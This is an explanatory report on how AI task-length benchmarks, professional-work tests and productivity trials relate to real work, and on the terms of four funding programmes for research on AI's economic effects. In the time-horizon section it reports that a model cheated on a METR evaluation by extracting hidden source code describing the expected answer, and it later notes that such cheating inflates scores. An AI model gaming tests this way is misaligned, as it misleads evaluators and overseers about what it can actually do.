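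In February 2025 Open Philanthropy returned to benchmarks with a narrower aim. Its *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations started from the same disagreement among experts, but it supported "if-then commitments" rather than trying to settle the disagreement. In such a commitment, a developer promises to take a step, such as pausing training, if its model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Sceptics can accept this promise because they expect that nobody will ever have to keep it. But it works only if someone can tell when a model has reached that level.

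New benchmarks now had to measure skills relevant to a global catastrophe, such as automating AI research, hacking, or undermining human oversight, so a bookkeeping test would no longer have qualified. They had to be hard enough that a very good score would be compelling evidence of danger. The call also covered the general science of evaluation and outsiders' access to models. Applications closed in April 2025. Most of the evidence on whether scores predict ordinary work has come from other research since then.

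### Task length as a yardstick

METR, which ran the 2025 trial with programmers, has the best-known answer to the demand for a gradual scale. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to complete it. In the procedure described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, and the model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

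The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Suppose a model solves 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The curve through those two points has b = 1 and a horizon of two hours. The table compares this model with an invented successor that has the same b and a horizon of 40 hours, a full working week.

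| Time a person needs | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 99% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 20% | 83% |
| 40 hours | 5% | 50% |

The successor can do a week's work half the time, but it still fails at one in six tasks that take a day. If an employer needs 99% reliability, the limit is about 24 minutes. (METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short.)

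These percentages are averages over different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer can leave the tasks that AI always fails at to people, but has to check all of the AI's work in the mixed group.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can run by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

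### Why the horizon became hard to measure

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from just under 3 hours to just over 12. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

The new edition used 228 tasks instead of 170, and some results changed a lot, mainly because of changes to the tasks and random variation between runs. GPT-5's result rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The time people needed was also least certain for the tasks that test the strongest models. Only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

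By May 2026 METR was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June then ran into a different problem, which was that the model cheated. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
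| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the 11.3-hour estimate could be too low. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

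In the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

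The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92. The doubling time hardly changes because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount cancels out when comparing old and new models. The error wouldn't cancel if METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

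Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't add the same amount of difficulty each time, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for developers than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was easier than it looked, and the later progress is more impressive.

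Even a perfectly measured horizon would not be a forecast about jobs. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one a new employee could do in two hours. A colleague who knows the code might need much less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test scored it.

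### Professional work, judged by professionals

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, comes closer to what Open Philanthropy wanted for ordinary jobs. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on real products of their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other members of the same profession compare the AI's product with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

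When GDPval launched, graders rated the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as the human or better in just under 48% of comparisons. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 83%. An employer can't hand over 83% of the work, because someone has to find the 17% that the model does worse, and may have to read all of its output to do so. GDPval also supplies the instructions and files at the start, whereas a real client often leaves out something important or changes her mind halfway through.

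A newer test shows how much the choice of task and standard matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two models at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The best models of late 2026 evidently can't yet replace Epoch's employees. But this was one employer with unusual, research-heavy work, and a draft that falls short of an employee's may still save the employee time.

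### The programmers who felt faster

METR ran a randomised trial in the first half of 2025 to test whether AI saves time for people who stay in charge of the work. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks, including bug fixes, that they planned to do anyway on large open-source projects. The tasks took about two hours on average. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

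Before the trial, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Instead, it increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still thought AI had cut their time by about 20%.

The result looked strange next to the benchmarks of the time, but the two are easier to reconcile because METR's horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour by that measure. The trial's tasks took about two hours for programmers who knew their projects thoroughly, and would probably have taken newcomers longer. Much of what the model produced wasn't good enough to use, and the programmers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions.

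METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, but the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

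To see how much this can distort a trial, suppose a programmer has ten one-hour jobs. AI would save 40 minutes on five of them and nothing on the rest, so the true saving is a third (200 of 600 minutes). If she holds back four of the jobs where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 11% (40 of 360 minutes), even if the remaining six are randomised correctly.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Timing the work was difficult too, because when a programmer has several agents working on different jobs at once, it is unclear how much of her time to count toward each job.

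In November 2026 METR tried to get around the refusals by giving every participant AI and randomising which model they used. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program that trains a model. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

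Participants in this design don't have to give up AI, and because they all work on the same task, they can't hold back tasks that suit AI. But the design compares two models, so it can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. The task is also scored by time, and AI has improved most on that kind of work.

### What now separates scores from practice

AI can now finish a week's worth of programming, so it is more than the parlour trick some people took it for in 2023. But three years later, it has not automated most remote jobs, as others expected. People now argue mostly about why models do so much better on tests than at real work.

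One popular explanation in 2023 was that models lose track of a task after a few minutes. That is no longer true of newer models, at least for work that a computer can check. The 19% slowdown from METR's first trial is also out of date. By early 2026, METR believed programmers were getting more out of AI than they had in that trial, although it couldn't say how much more.

The best-supported explanation now is that models improve fastest where correct answers are easy to check. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much simpler when software can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

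METR's newest tasks give similar evidence. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. That rating is hard to reconcile with the staff finding no design useful, unless the bar is rather low.

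Missing context is probably the next most important cause. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. Naam (2026) tried to quantify the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, the horizons he cites as extrapolations of METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He takes this as evidence that influential forecasts of AI progress are badly wrong.

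That conclusion is too strong, because the long horizons are estimates from Epoch's capability index, not METR's measurements. The companies' tasks also differ from METR's in more than one way. If the companies measured task length by the time their own staff would need, that explains some of the gap, since an employee who knows the project is faster than METR's contractors. But the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply.

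Cheating explains more of the gap between test scores and real work than it did with earlier models. A model can raise its score by finding a test's hidden answers, but work for a client has no hidden answers to find. Reliability also still matters, because a model fails about half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, and someone has to check which attempts failed. Better models fail less often, but their remaining failures may be harder to spot.

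Judgment will be the hardest of these to track. An expert has to mark each attempt, experts disagree, and there is often no human completion time for comparison. Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, so the people who disagreed in 2023 may have to watch how employers use AI instead.

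## Four funding calls and their terms

Finding out how employers use AI takes money, and often data that only an AI company holds. Between December 2025 and July 2026, four organisations offered researchers one or both. The first call, *Project AI Evidence* (2025), came from J-PAL, a network of economists based at MIT that specialises in randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. In June, OpenAI opened its Economic Research Exchange and Coefficient Giving published *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*. In July, Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) set out what the company wants to learn with $200 million.

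The four funders want to know different things, but all of them could support work relevant to the same person, such as a woman in Nairobi who answers customers' emails for an outsourcing firm that has just bought an AI system. OpenAI could support an economist studying whether firms that use its tools advertise fewer jobs like hers. Anthropic could fund a team to give longer income support to a random half of the people who lose such jobs and compare how the two halves fare. J-PAL could fund a trial of an AI career adviser that helps her find other work. Coefficient Giving could pay for a quarterly survey of earnings in outsourcing, or for advisers to help her government cope when it collects less tax on wages.

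OpenAI mainly wants to describe AI's effects, while Anthropic wants to test remedies for them. J-PAL tests AI as a remedy for other problems, and Coefficient Giving pays people to prepare for much more powerful AI.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | J-PAL | Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ten, on jobs, employers, households, education, unequal access, small firms, public services, innovation, markets and AI's value | Workplace design, retraining, income support, workers' stakes in AI's gains, public investment | Whether AI tools improve jobs, health, farming, education, finance and public services | How to protect and improve health and incomes if AI transforms the world, especially in poorer countries |
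| Money per project | $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for an assistant | Mostly $5–30 million, never under $1 million | Up to $200,000 for a trial or $75,000 for a pilot | From under $100,000 to $10 million, out of $10–30 million in all |
| Who may apply | Researchers, preferably with a record in the field or unique data | Universities, research institutes, experienced non-profits | Members of J-PAL's network, who may add outsiders | Anyone, including individuals and some companies |
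| Timescale | 2 to 12 months | No fixed length | Until September 2027 at the latest | Up to two years by default |
| Preferred methods | Analysis of usage data, with causal designs where the question needs them | Large randomised trials, ambitious pilots | Randomised trials, and pilots that lead to them | Policy work, new organisations, applied research |
| Data | Approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement | No rule in the agenda | Trials must publish de-identified data | No rule in the call |
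| Publication | Coordinated with OpenAI | Findings shared publicly at milestones | Public paper and preliminary results | Usually some public communication or policy work |

### What the money can buy

OpenAI pays at most $115,000 in cash for a year-long project. It chose 14 teams, so the first round can cost up to about $1.6 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's fund. The offer's value is in the data. The cash is enough for the work, because a study of existing records needs little more than an economist, an assistant and a computer.

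Testing a remedy is expensive because someone has to pay for the remedy. For a trial with two equal groups, the number of participants needed is roughly

N ≈ 31.4 × p(1 − p)/d²,

where p is the share of people who would find work anyway and d is the smallest improvement the trial should be able to detect. (The 31.4 gives an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.) Suppose 60% of laid-off office workers find a job within a year, and a retraining course might raise this to 65%. The trial needs about 3,000 people, half of whom take the course. At $8,000 each, the training alone costs $12 million. Detecting an improvement of 2 points would take almost 19,000 people and $75 million.

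J-PAL's largest grant would pay for 25 people to take that course. Its grants can be this small because a partner usually runs the programme already, so the money can go mostly on measuring it. One of its trials, for example, involves caseworkers in the French public employment service. Relying on partners limits J-PAL to programmes that somebody is willing to run.

Much of Anthropic's list consists of policies that hardly anyone has tried at scale, such as guaranteed jobs, long-term unconditional incomes, and investment accounts that would give people a share in AI's profits before they lose any work. Anthropic also suggests a "fire drill" in which a US state would suddenly expand its most promising training schemes. This is a good idea, because a scheme that works for 300 motivated trainees may run out of good instructors or job vacancies when it takes 30,000.

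A year earlier, Anthropic offered awards of $10,000 to $50,000 for research that economists could finish within six months, and planned to make 20 to 50 of them, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*. It now says that it can do the most good by funding large projects, and that managing many small grants was hard. With awards of $5 million to $30 million each, the new fund will support roughly 7 to 40 projects. A doctoral student with an idea for using an existing dataset has no obvious way to get funding, although Anthropic is interested in partners that could run a programme of small pilots.

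The time limits also restrict what researchers can learn. J-PAL expected to announce the winners of its latest round in May 2026, and MIT typically takes another 90 days to set up a grant. That leaves about 13 months to spend the money. In that time, researchers could test whether advice from an app helps farmers earn more from a harvest, but not whether children taught with AI find better jobs. Anthropic does want to follow students into the labour market, and partly because this takes many years, it asks for public findings along the way.

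Coefficient Giving prefers funding people to work on a problem to paying for an academic paper specified in advance, and it is very unlikely to fund research that has no clear path to a decision. It excludes projects that simply use AI to improve health or schooling, which are J-PAL's main focus. Two of its example projects would fill gaps in measurement. One would adapt American exposure scores to countries where many people work informally. The other is the quarterly survey of outsourcing, which would also cover transcription and content moderation. Applicants must take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the world within years, so the call is a poor fit for researchers who expect AI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet did.

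### What OpenAI's researchers control

OpenAI (2026) promises that the Exchange will produce "credible, independent evidence". Researchers keep control of study design and analysis, and they or their assistants must do the hands-on work, but the company controls what comes before and after the analysis.

OpenAI first chooses the projects. It may interview applicants whose proposals match its current priorities and give a technical screening to whoever would handle the data. The priorities include topics that could reflect badly on the company, such as which workers AI displaces, who fails to benefit, and whether businesses become dependent on a platform. But every applicant has to explain how OpenAI's data would help, which favours questions about people who use its products.

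Researchers then work under a non-disclosure agreement and never see conversations, so they have to rely on OpenAI's labels for what users were doing. They can't read a sample of messages to check how often the labels are wrong. Google's tests of its own labels showed that such labels can be wrong quite often. Other economists can't rerun the analysis unless OpenAI gives them access too.

Finally, researchers share interim findings with OpenAI and coordinate publication with it, for four stated purposes: accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". A privacy check is reasonable, and government agencies that open confidential records to researchers carry out similar ones. "Appropriate context" is vaguer and could cover anything from a missing footnote to an unwelcome conclusion. The call sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify who decides if the two sides disagree.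 It requires at least one written output, but a memo is enough, so a team could meet its obligations without publishing anything.

All these terms are preliminary, and the contracts with individual teams may be better or worse. Most of the worry would go away if the contracts limited OpenAI's objections to privacy, law and factual errors, and let researchers publish if OpenAI had not replied after, say, 30 days.

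### What company money has done to other fields

Medicine has the best evidence on whether such worries are justified. The Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical research, analysed 48 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by sponsor. According to *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, the analysis found that industry-sponsored studies were more likely to find that a product worked, less likely to find harms, and more likely to conclude that it was beneficial.

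Outside funding seems to make a difference even when it covers only part of a trial. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Bias may not explain all of this gap, since a company may be most willing to fund a trial alone when it has good reason to believe in the drug.

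Sponsors can get such results without falsifying anything. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* identifies two likely mechanisms, holding back unfavourable studies and choosing designs that suit the product. Sponsors can, for example, choose an easy comparison. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, a 2006 overview found that most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same one. An AI company could similarly compare its chatbot with no help at all, when most people would otherwise use a search engine or ask a colleague.

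The size of the effect in medicine probably doesn't carry over to economics. A drug company may need a favourable trial before it can sell a product, but OpenAI can sell ChatGPT regardless of what 14 teams of economists find. Influence over which questions get studied is more likely to carry over. In one analysis of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. Even if all those studies were sound, the public would have learned more about exercise than about the industry's products.

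Social media is a closer comparison. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half of the research in top journals had ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were undisclosed. Reviewers and editors often had undisclosed ties too. Research with industry ties focused less on the effects of platform-wide features. This is a correlation, and researchers who wanted to study those features may never have been offered money, but either way, readers of industry-tied research learn less about them.

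Anthropic's agenda has some of the same tilt. All five of its areas are about helping workers and governments adapt, and none covers whether releasing models more slowly would protect jobs. (The Anthropic Institute does ask whether companies could control how fast AI spreads.) The parallel with exercise research is limited, though, because the agenda also invites studies of taxes on computing power and automation, which Anthropic itself might have to pay.

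OpenAI and Anthropic also have different kinds of leverage. A tenured professor is unlikely to distort a result for $25,000, but she may want OpenAI's data for her next paper as well. A $20 million grant from Anthropic could fund a research centre for years, and its director will be thinking about the renewal.

The economist Stephen Kinsella asks who will fund dissent if companies with a stake in AI fund the research on its economics. Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026) reports his question and is pessimistic, calling most economists "very little better than scribes for hire". Kinsella is more hopeful because he expects any new orthodoxy to leave questions unanswered, and he thinks these may eventually lead people to challenge it. That could take a long time if the challengers can't get the data.

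AI companies also have ties to academics through jobs and fellowships. OpenAI has three professors working part-time as economists in residence and three graduate students as visiting researchers. Microsoft runs a fellowship programme for outside scholars, and its *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* introduces the group from its third research call. Imas and Korinek, whose work on productivity and transformative AI has shaped the field, were among several academics on leave from their universities to work for AI companies in July, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. The article points out that such hires keep some of the authority of an outside expert, and that employees of social media companies have accused their employers of keeping research on harm to users private. As more leading economists take these jobs, journals will find it harder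 to recruit qualified referees who have no stake in the results.

The companies answer that they can't do this research alone and that nobody else has the data. Anthropic says that no single organisation, AI developers included, can answer the questions about AI's economic effects. OpenAI argues that its records can show researchers more than traditional datasets do. Both points are true. If every university refused OpenAI's terms, OpenAI's own staff would still analyse the logs, and outsiders would know less. That is a good reason to accept the data, but it doesn't justify an open-ended review of what researchers write about it.

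### J-PAL's open-data rule

J-PAL's terms make unfavourable results harder to hide. Researchers with a grant for a full trial must enter it in a public registry within three months of starting, so anyone can see if a result is missing. They must give J-PAL preliminary results within a year of the grant's end, which it posts on its website. They must also publish de-identified data within three years of finishing data collection, or within 60 days of a journal accepting the paper, so others can rerun the analysis without asking permission.

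A team that collects its last data in September 2027 could wait three years, until September 2030, to publish them, and by then the tool it tested will probably be several versions old. The data would still help people check the study, but they wouldn't be much help to a ministry deciding what to buy.

OpenAI couldn't simply adopt the same rule. Unlike trial participants, who can agree in advance to the release of their data, ChatGPT's users haven't done so, and detailed records can identify people even without their names. OpenAI could still publish a list of projects with their planned analyses, release the code, and let a second team repeat the work inside its systems.

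J-PAL also has ties to industry. Its backers include Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Amazon Web Services, according to MIT News' *New J-PAL research and policy initiative to test and scale AI innovations*. In a trial listed in J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence (PAIE)*, researchers are working with Google's own forecasting team to evaluate flood warnings, though the money comes from a different J-PAL fund. J-PAL discloses on the same page that its executive director sits on the board of Rocket Learning, which develops AI lessons for young children in India. In its *PAIE RFP2 RCT Proposal Guidelines*, J-PAL asks for evidence that the organisation running a programme agrees to the research design, which gives that organisation some say in how researchers test it. Open data makes it easier to find out whether these interests affected a result, but it doesn't remove them.

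### The projects chosen so far

OpenAI announced its 14 teams in August, and 11 of them include someone at an American university. OpenAI evidently didn't choose only economists who had already found large effects. One of the researchers is Anders Humlum, whose study of Danish workers found that chatbots had no effect on average earnings or hours.

J-PAL's first round received more than 100 expressions of interest and supported four trials and four pilots in seven countries, according to J-PAL's *Leading on AI for Social Good*. In Uganda, an app will judge the quality of coffee beans from farmers' photographs, and researchers plan to measure whether its advice raises incomes. A pilot in India and Kenya is studying whether teachers use the guidance AI gives them. Another project, with Italy's education ministry, tests whether AI tools can reduce the effect of teachers' unconscious biases on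 girls' and boys' results. Lorvo (2026) reports in *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* that a dozen projects were under way by March 2026.

The project in Tamil Nadu, India, shows what a trial can add to a good test score. Health workers record a patient's heartbeat with a cheap handheld device, and a model estimates how likely it is that the patient has had a heart attack without noticing. In *AI-Enhanced Handheld ECGs to Screen for Prior Myocardial Infarction in Rural India*, Wang, Schubert and colleagues tested the model on patients who were not in its training data. Among the 2.5% it rated most at risk, 9.3% showed signs of an earlier heart attack, about six times the usual rate. They estimate that screening this group would cost $1,999 for each year of life saved.

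In a group of 10,000 adults, the model would pick out 250, of whom about 23 would show those signs. It would miss roughly 130 others with the same signs. The estimate of life-years saved also assumes that the 23 get treatment, but some may distrust the result, live far from a hospital or stop taking the pills. J-PAL's *Scalable AI for Diagnosis of Silent Heart Attacks in Tamil Nadu, India* describes preparations for a randomised trial, which will test whether the tool leads to more diagnoses and better follow-up.

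In a completed trial that predates ChatGPT, Bruno Ferman and other J-PAL researchers studied software that marks practice essays by Brazilian students in their last year of secondary school. They randomly assigned schools to get the software alone, the software with additional human markers, or neither. With the software, teachers gave students individual feedback more often, and essay scores improved. Adding human markers, who cost far more than software, didn't raise scores any further. MIT News reports that the programme narrowed the gap between state and private schools and is now spreading across Brazil. The trial measured the kind of essay that students had been practising, so it is weaker evidence that they write better in general.

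Few such studies have been completed, according to J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), and foundations are now paying for more. The Gates Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Wellcome have put $60 million into Evidence for AI in Health, which funds locally led evaluations in poorer countries, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. J-PAL runs the programme with the African Population and Health Research Center. The 2026 call was for tools that help frontline health workers make clinical decisions, and researchers outside J-PAL's network could apply. J-PAL also works with Schmidt Sciences to study how generative AI affects productivity and workers' welfare, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. J-PAL is therefore involved in three of the main programmes for such trials, and its preference for randomised designs will shape much of what governments in those countries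 learn about AI.

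## How the work is divided

Most organisations that study AI's effects have something the others can't easily get. J-PAL, for example, can test whether an AI tutor raises exam marks, but it can't see what the same pupils ask ChatGPT at home. OpenAI has records of those questions but no access to the pupils' marks.

| Body | Typical question | Evidence or other advantage | Speed | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
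| AI companies | What do people do with our models? | Usage logs, unreleased models | Weeks to months | See only their own customers and choose what to publish |
| AI safety institutes | Could AI cause severe harm? | Tests before release, knowledge of crime and security threats | Weeks to months | Neglect harms that are mild but common |
| Statistical agencies | How many firms and people use AI? | Compulsory records of jobs and pay | Two weeks to two years | Ask fixed questions about a changing technology |
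| Academics and independent evaluators | What difference does AI make? | Methods for establishing causes, freedom to publish | Usually a year or more | Study what they can get data on |
| Foundations | What would nobody else pay for? | No data of their own, but money and no AI product to sell | One to several years | Fund work that fits their own expectations about AI |
| Payroll and payment firms | What happens at firms that buy AI? | Monthly records of pay or spending | Months | See only their own clients |

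Companies as well as governments now hold employment records. The research on young workers' jobs relies on data from ADP, which runs the payroll for one in six American workers, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

### Why the work splits this way

Cost explains part of the division. An AI company collects logs anyway, so studying them takes only staff and computing power. A university can afford a national survey. The one used in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) costs $5.50 per completed questionnaire, or about $27,500 for a round of 5,000 people, before salaries. A retraining trial that costs $12 million needs funding from a foundation, a government or a rich company.

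Companies keep their logs internal for privacy reasons, but outside researchers can use privacy law to obtain some of the same conversations from users. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), volunteers requested their ChatGPT histories, gave them to the researchers and answered a survey. This method lets a small academic team read whole conversations that OpenAI's academic partners never see, though only from people who agree to share them.

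Incentives also affect who does which work. Companies have commercial reasons to study their customers, but few to publish figures that make them easy to compare with rivals. Academics get more credit for new findings than for asking the same question every quarter, which is the job of statistical agencies. But those agencies are struggling with rising costs and falling response rates, according to the National Science Foundation's description of a grant to improve American economic statistics.

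### Joining the records

To find out whether using AI raises a worker's pay, a researcher has to observe the same person's AI use and pay. These are recorded separately, use in logs and pay in tax records.

The Danish study came closest. Humlum and Vestergaard drew their sample from the official employment register and sent invitations to the digital mailbox that every Dane has, so they could match every respondent to the records. They found that the earnings of chatbot users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. People often change occupation because the new one pays better, so this is only weak evidence that AI helped. They also had to rely on workers' memories of their chatbot use.

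In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) joined records for firms instead of people. For 21,559 American firms, they matched the expense company Ramp's data on payments to AI vendors with staff numbers that Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Among the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, headcount was 10.2% higher over the next two years than if they had grown like similar firms that adopted later. Entry-level headcount was 12% higher. The other adopters showed no detectable change.

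A firm that is about to expand has reason to buy AI for the people it plans to hire, so the hiring may explain the spending. Kharazian and colleagues add to this problem by dividing a firm's first three months of AI spending by its headcount before adoption, which makes a firm that hires quickly and buys each new employee a subscription look like a heavier user. All three authors work for the two companies that supplied the data. Neither this study nor the Danish one found that adopters had cut jobs, but both could miss job losses at competitors that lost business to the adopters.

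Other researchers have linked people's conversations with AI to their well-being. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 Character.AI users donated their chats and answered a survey. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, as were those who used the chatbot more intensively. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on how accurately they modeled who donates.

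Matching a developer's logs to individual pay records would answer the original question better than any of these. The application form for OpenAI's *Economic Research Exchange* asks whether a project needs usage data linked to outside data, so one of its teams may be attempting something like this. Meanwhile, economists often link the two kinds of data by occupation, comparing how often Claude does an occupation's tasks with changes in that occupation's employment.

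Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, show that the estimated link between AI exposure and employment can depend on which conversations are used to measure exposure. They took a published score that combines the 2023 exposure ratings with each occupation's share of Claude conversations, and changed only the source of the conversations. With the earliest data from Claude's consumer product, a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure went with employment 0.12 percentage points lower. With the latest data, employment was 0.22 points lower. With data from Claude's business API, higher exposure went with higher employment.

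Yin and Ogut attribute the reversal to differences between the sources' customers. Computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of business ones. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the Claude data to match the workforce, the estimated effect on employment shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They may overstate the role of customers, since API requests also differ in kind from chats. Whatever the cause, a labour ministry can't rely much on an employment estimate that depends on which Claude product supplied the data.

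The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of academic economists in the United States, is making a more systematic attempt to join records. Its *Economic Measurement Research Institute*, led by Katharine Abraham and Matthew Shapiro, has $7 million from the National Science Foundation for the four years to September 2029. The grant's original description listed four projects, none about AI adoption. The institute now lists seven, two of them about AI. One links official surveys, administrative records and business data to produce indicators of AI and employment. The other combines several sources of business data to show which firms adopt AI and what happens to them afterwards.

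The institute has described each of these two projects in one sentence, neither of which mentions developers' logs, and lists no results yet. It also offers small grants for buying data, which should help economists who can't afford commercial records. According to NBER, a related project with Sloan Foundation money will hold conferences on using private payroll and transaction data to improve economic statistics.

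### Open models and agents

Anyone can download open-weight models, such as those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and run them on their own computers. The developers then have no logs of how people use the models, and government surveys are unlikely to include a question about which model a firm uses.

Downloads are the easiest thing to count. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) traces them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, back to June 2020. *The ATOM Report* (2026) follows about 1,500 open language models, which had more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. But download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A bank might download a model once and use it to answer a million customers, while an automated test might download the same model every night and do nothing with it. So the rankings differ, with Alibaba's Qwen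 models leading in downloads and DeepSeek's leading in traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of models from different developers.

Traffic records measure use more directly. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. By late 2025, about a third of the tokens went to open-weight models. More than half of those tokens were for role-play, a category that includes adult content, and another 15% to 20% were for programming. The logs of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini alone would give a poor idea of what people do with open models.

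The same data give a rare view of agents that work through programming interfaces. The average prompt grew about fourfold, to more than 6,000 tokens, and models increasingly called outside tools during a request. Programming rose from about 11% of all tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late November. The token share exaggerates how often people use AI for programming, because programming prompts are three to four times as long as others. Half of the tokens would come from only 20% to 25% of the requests.

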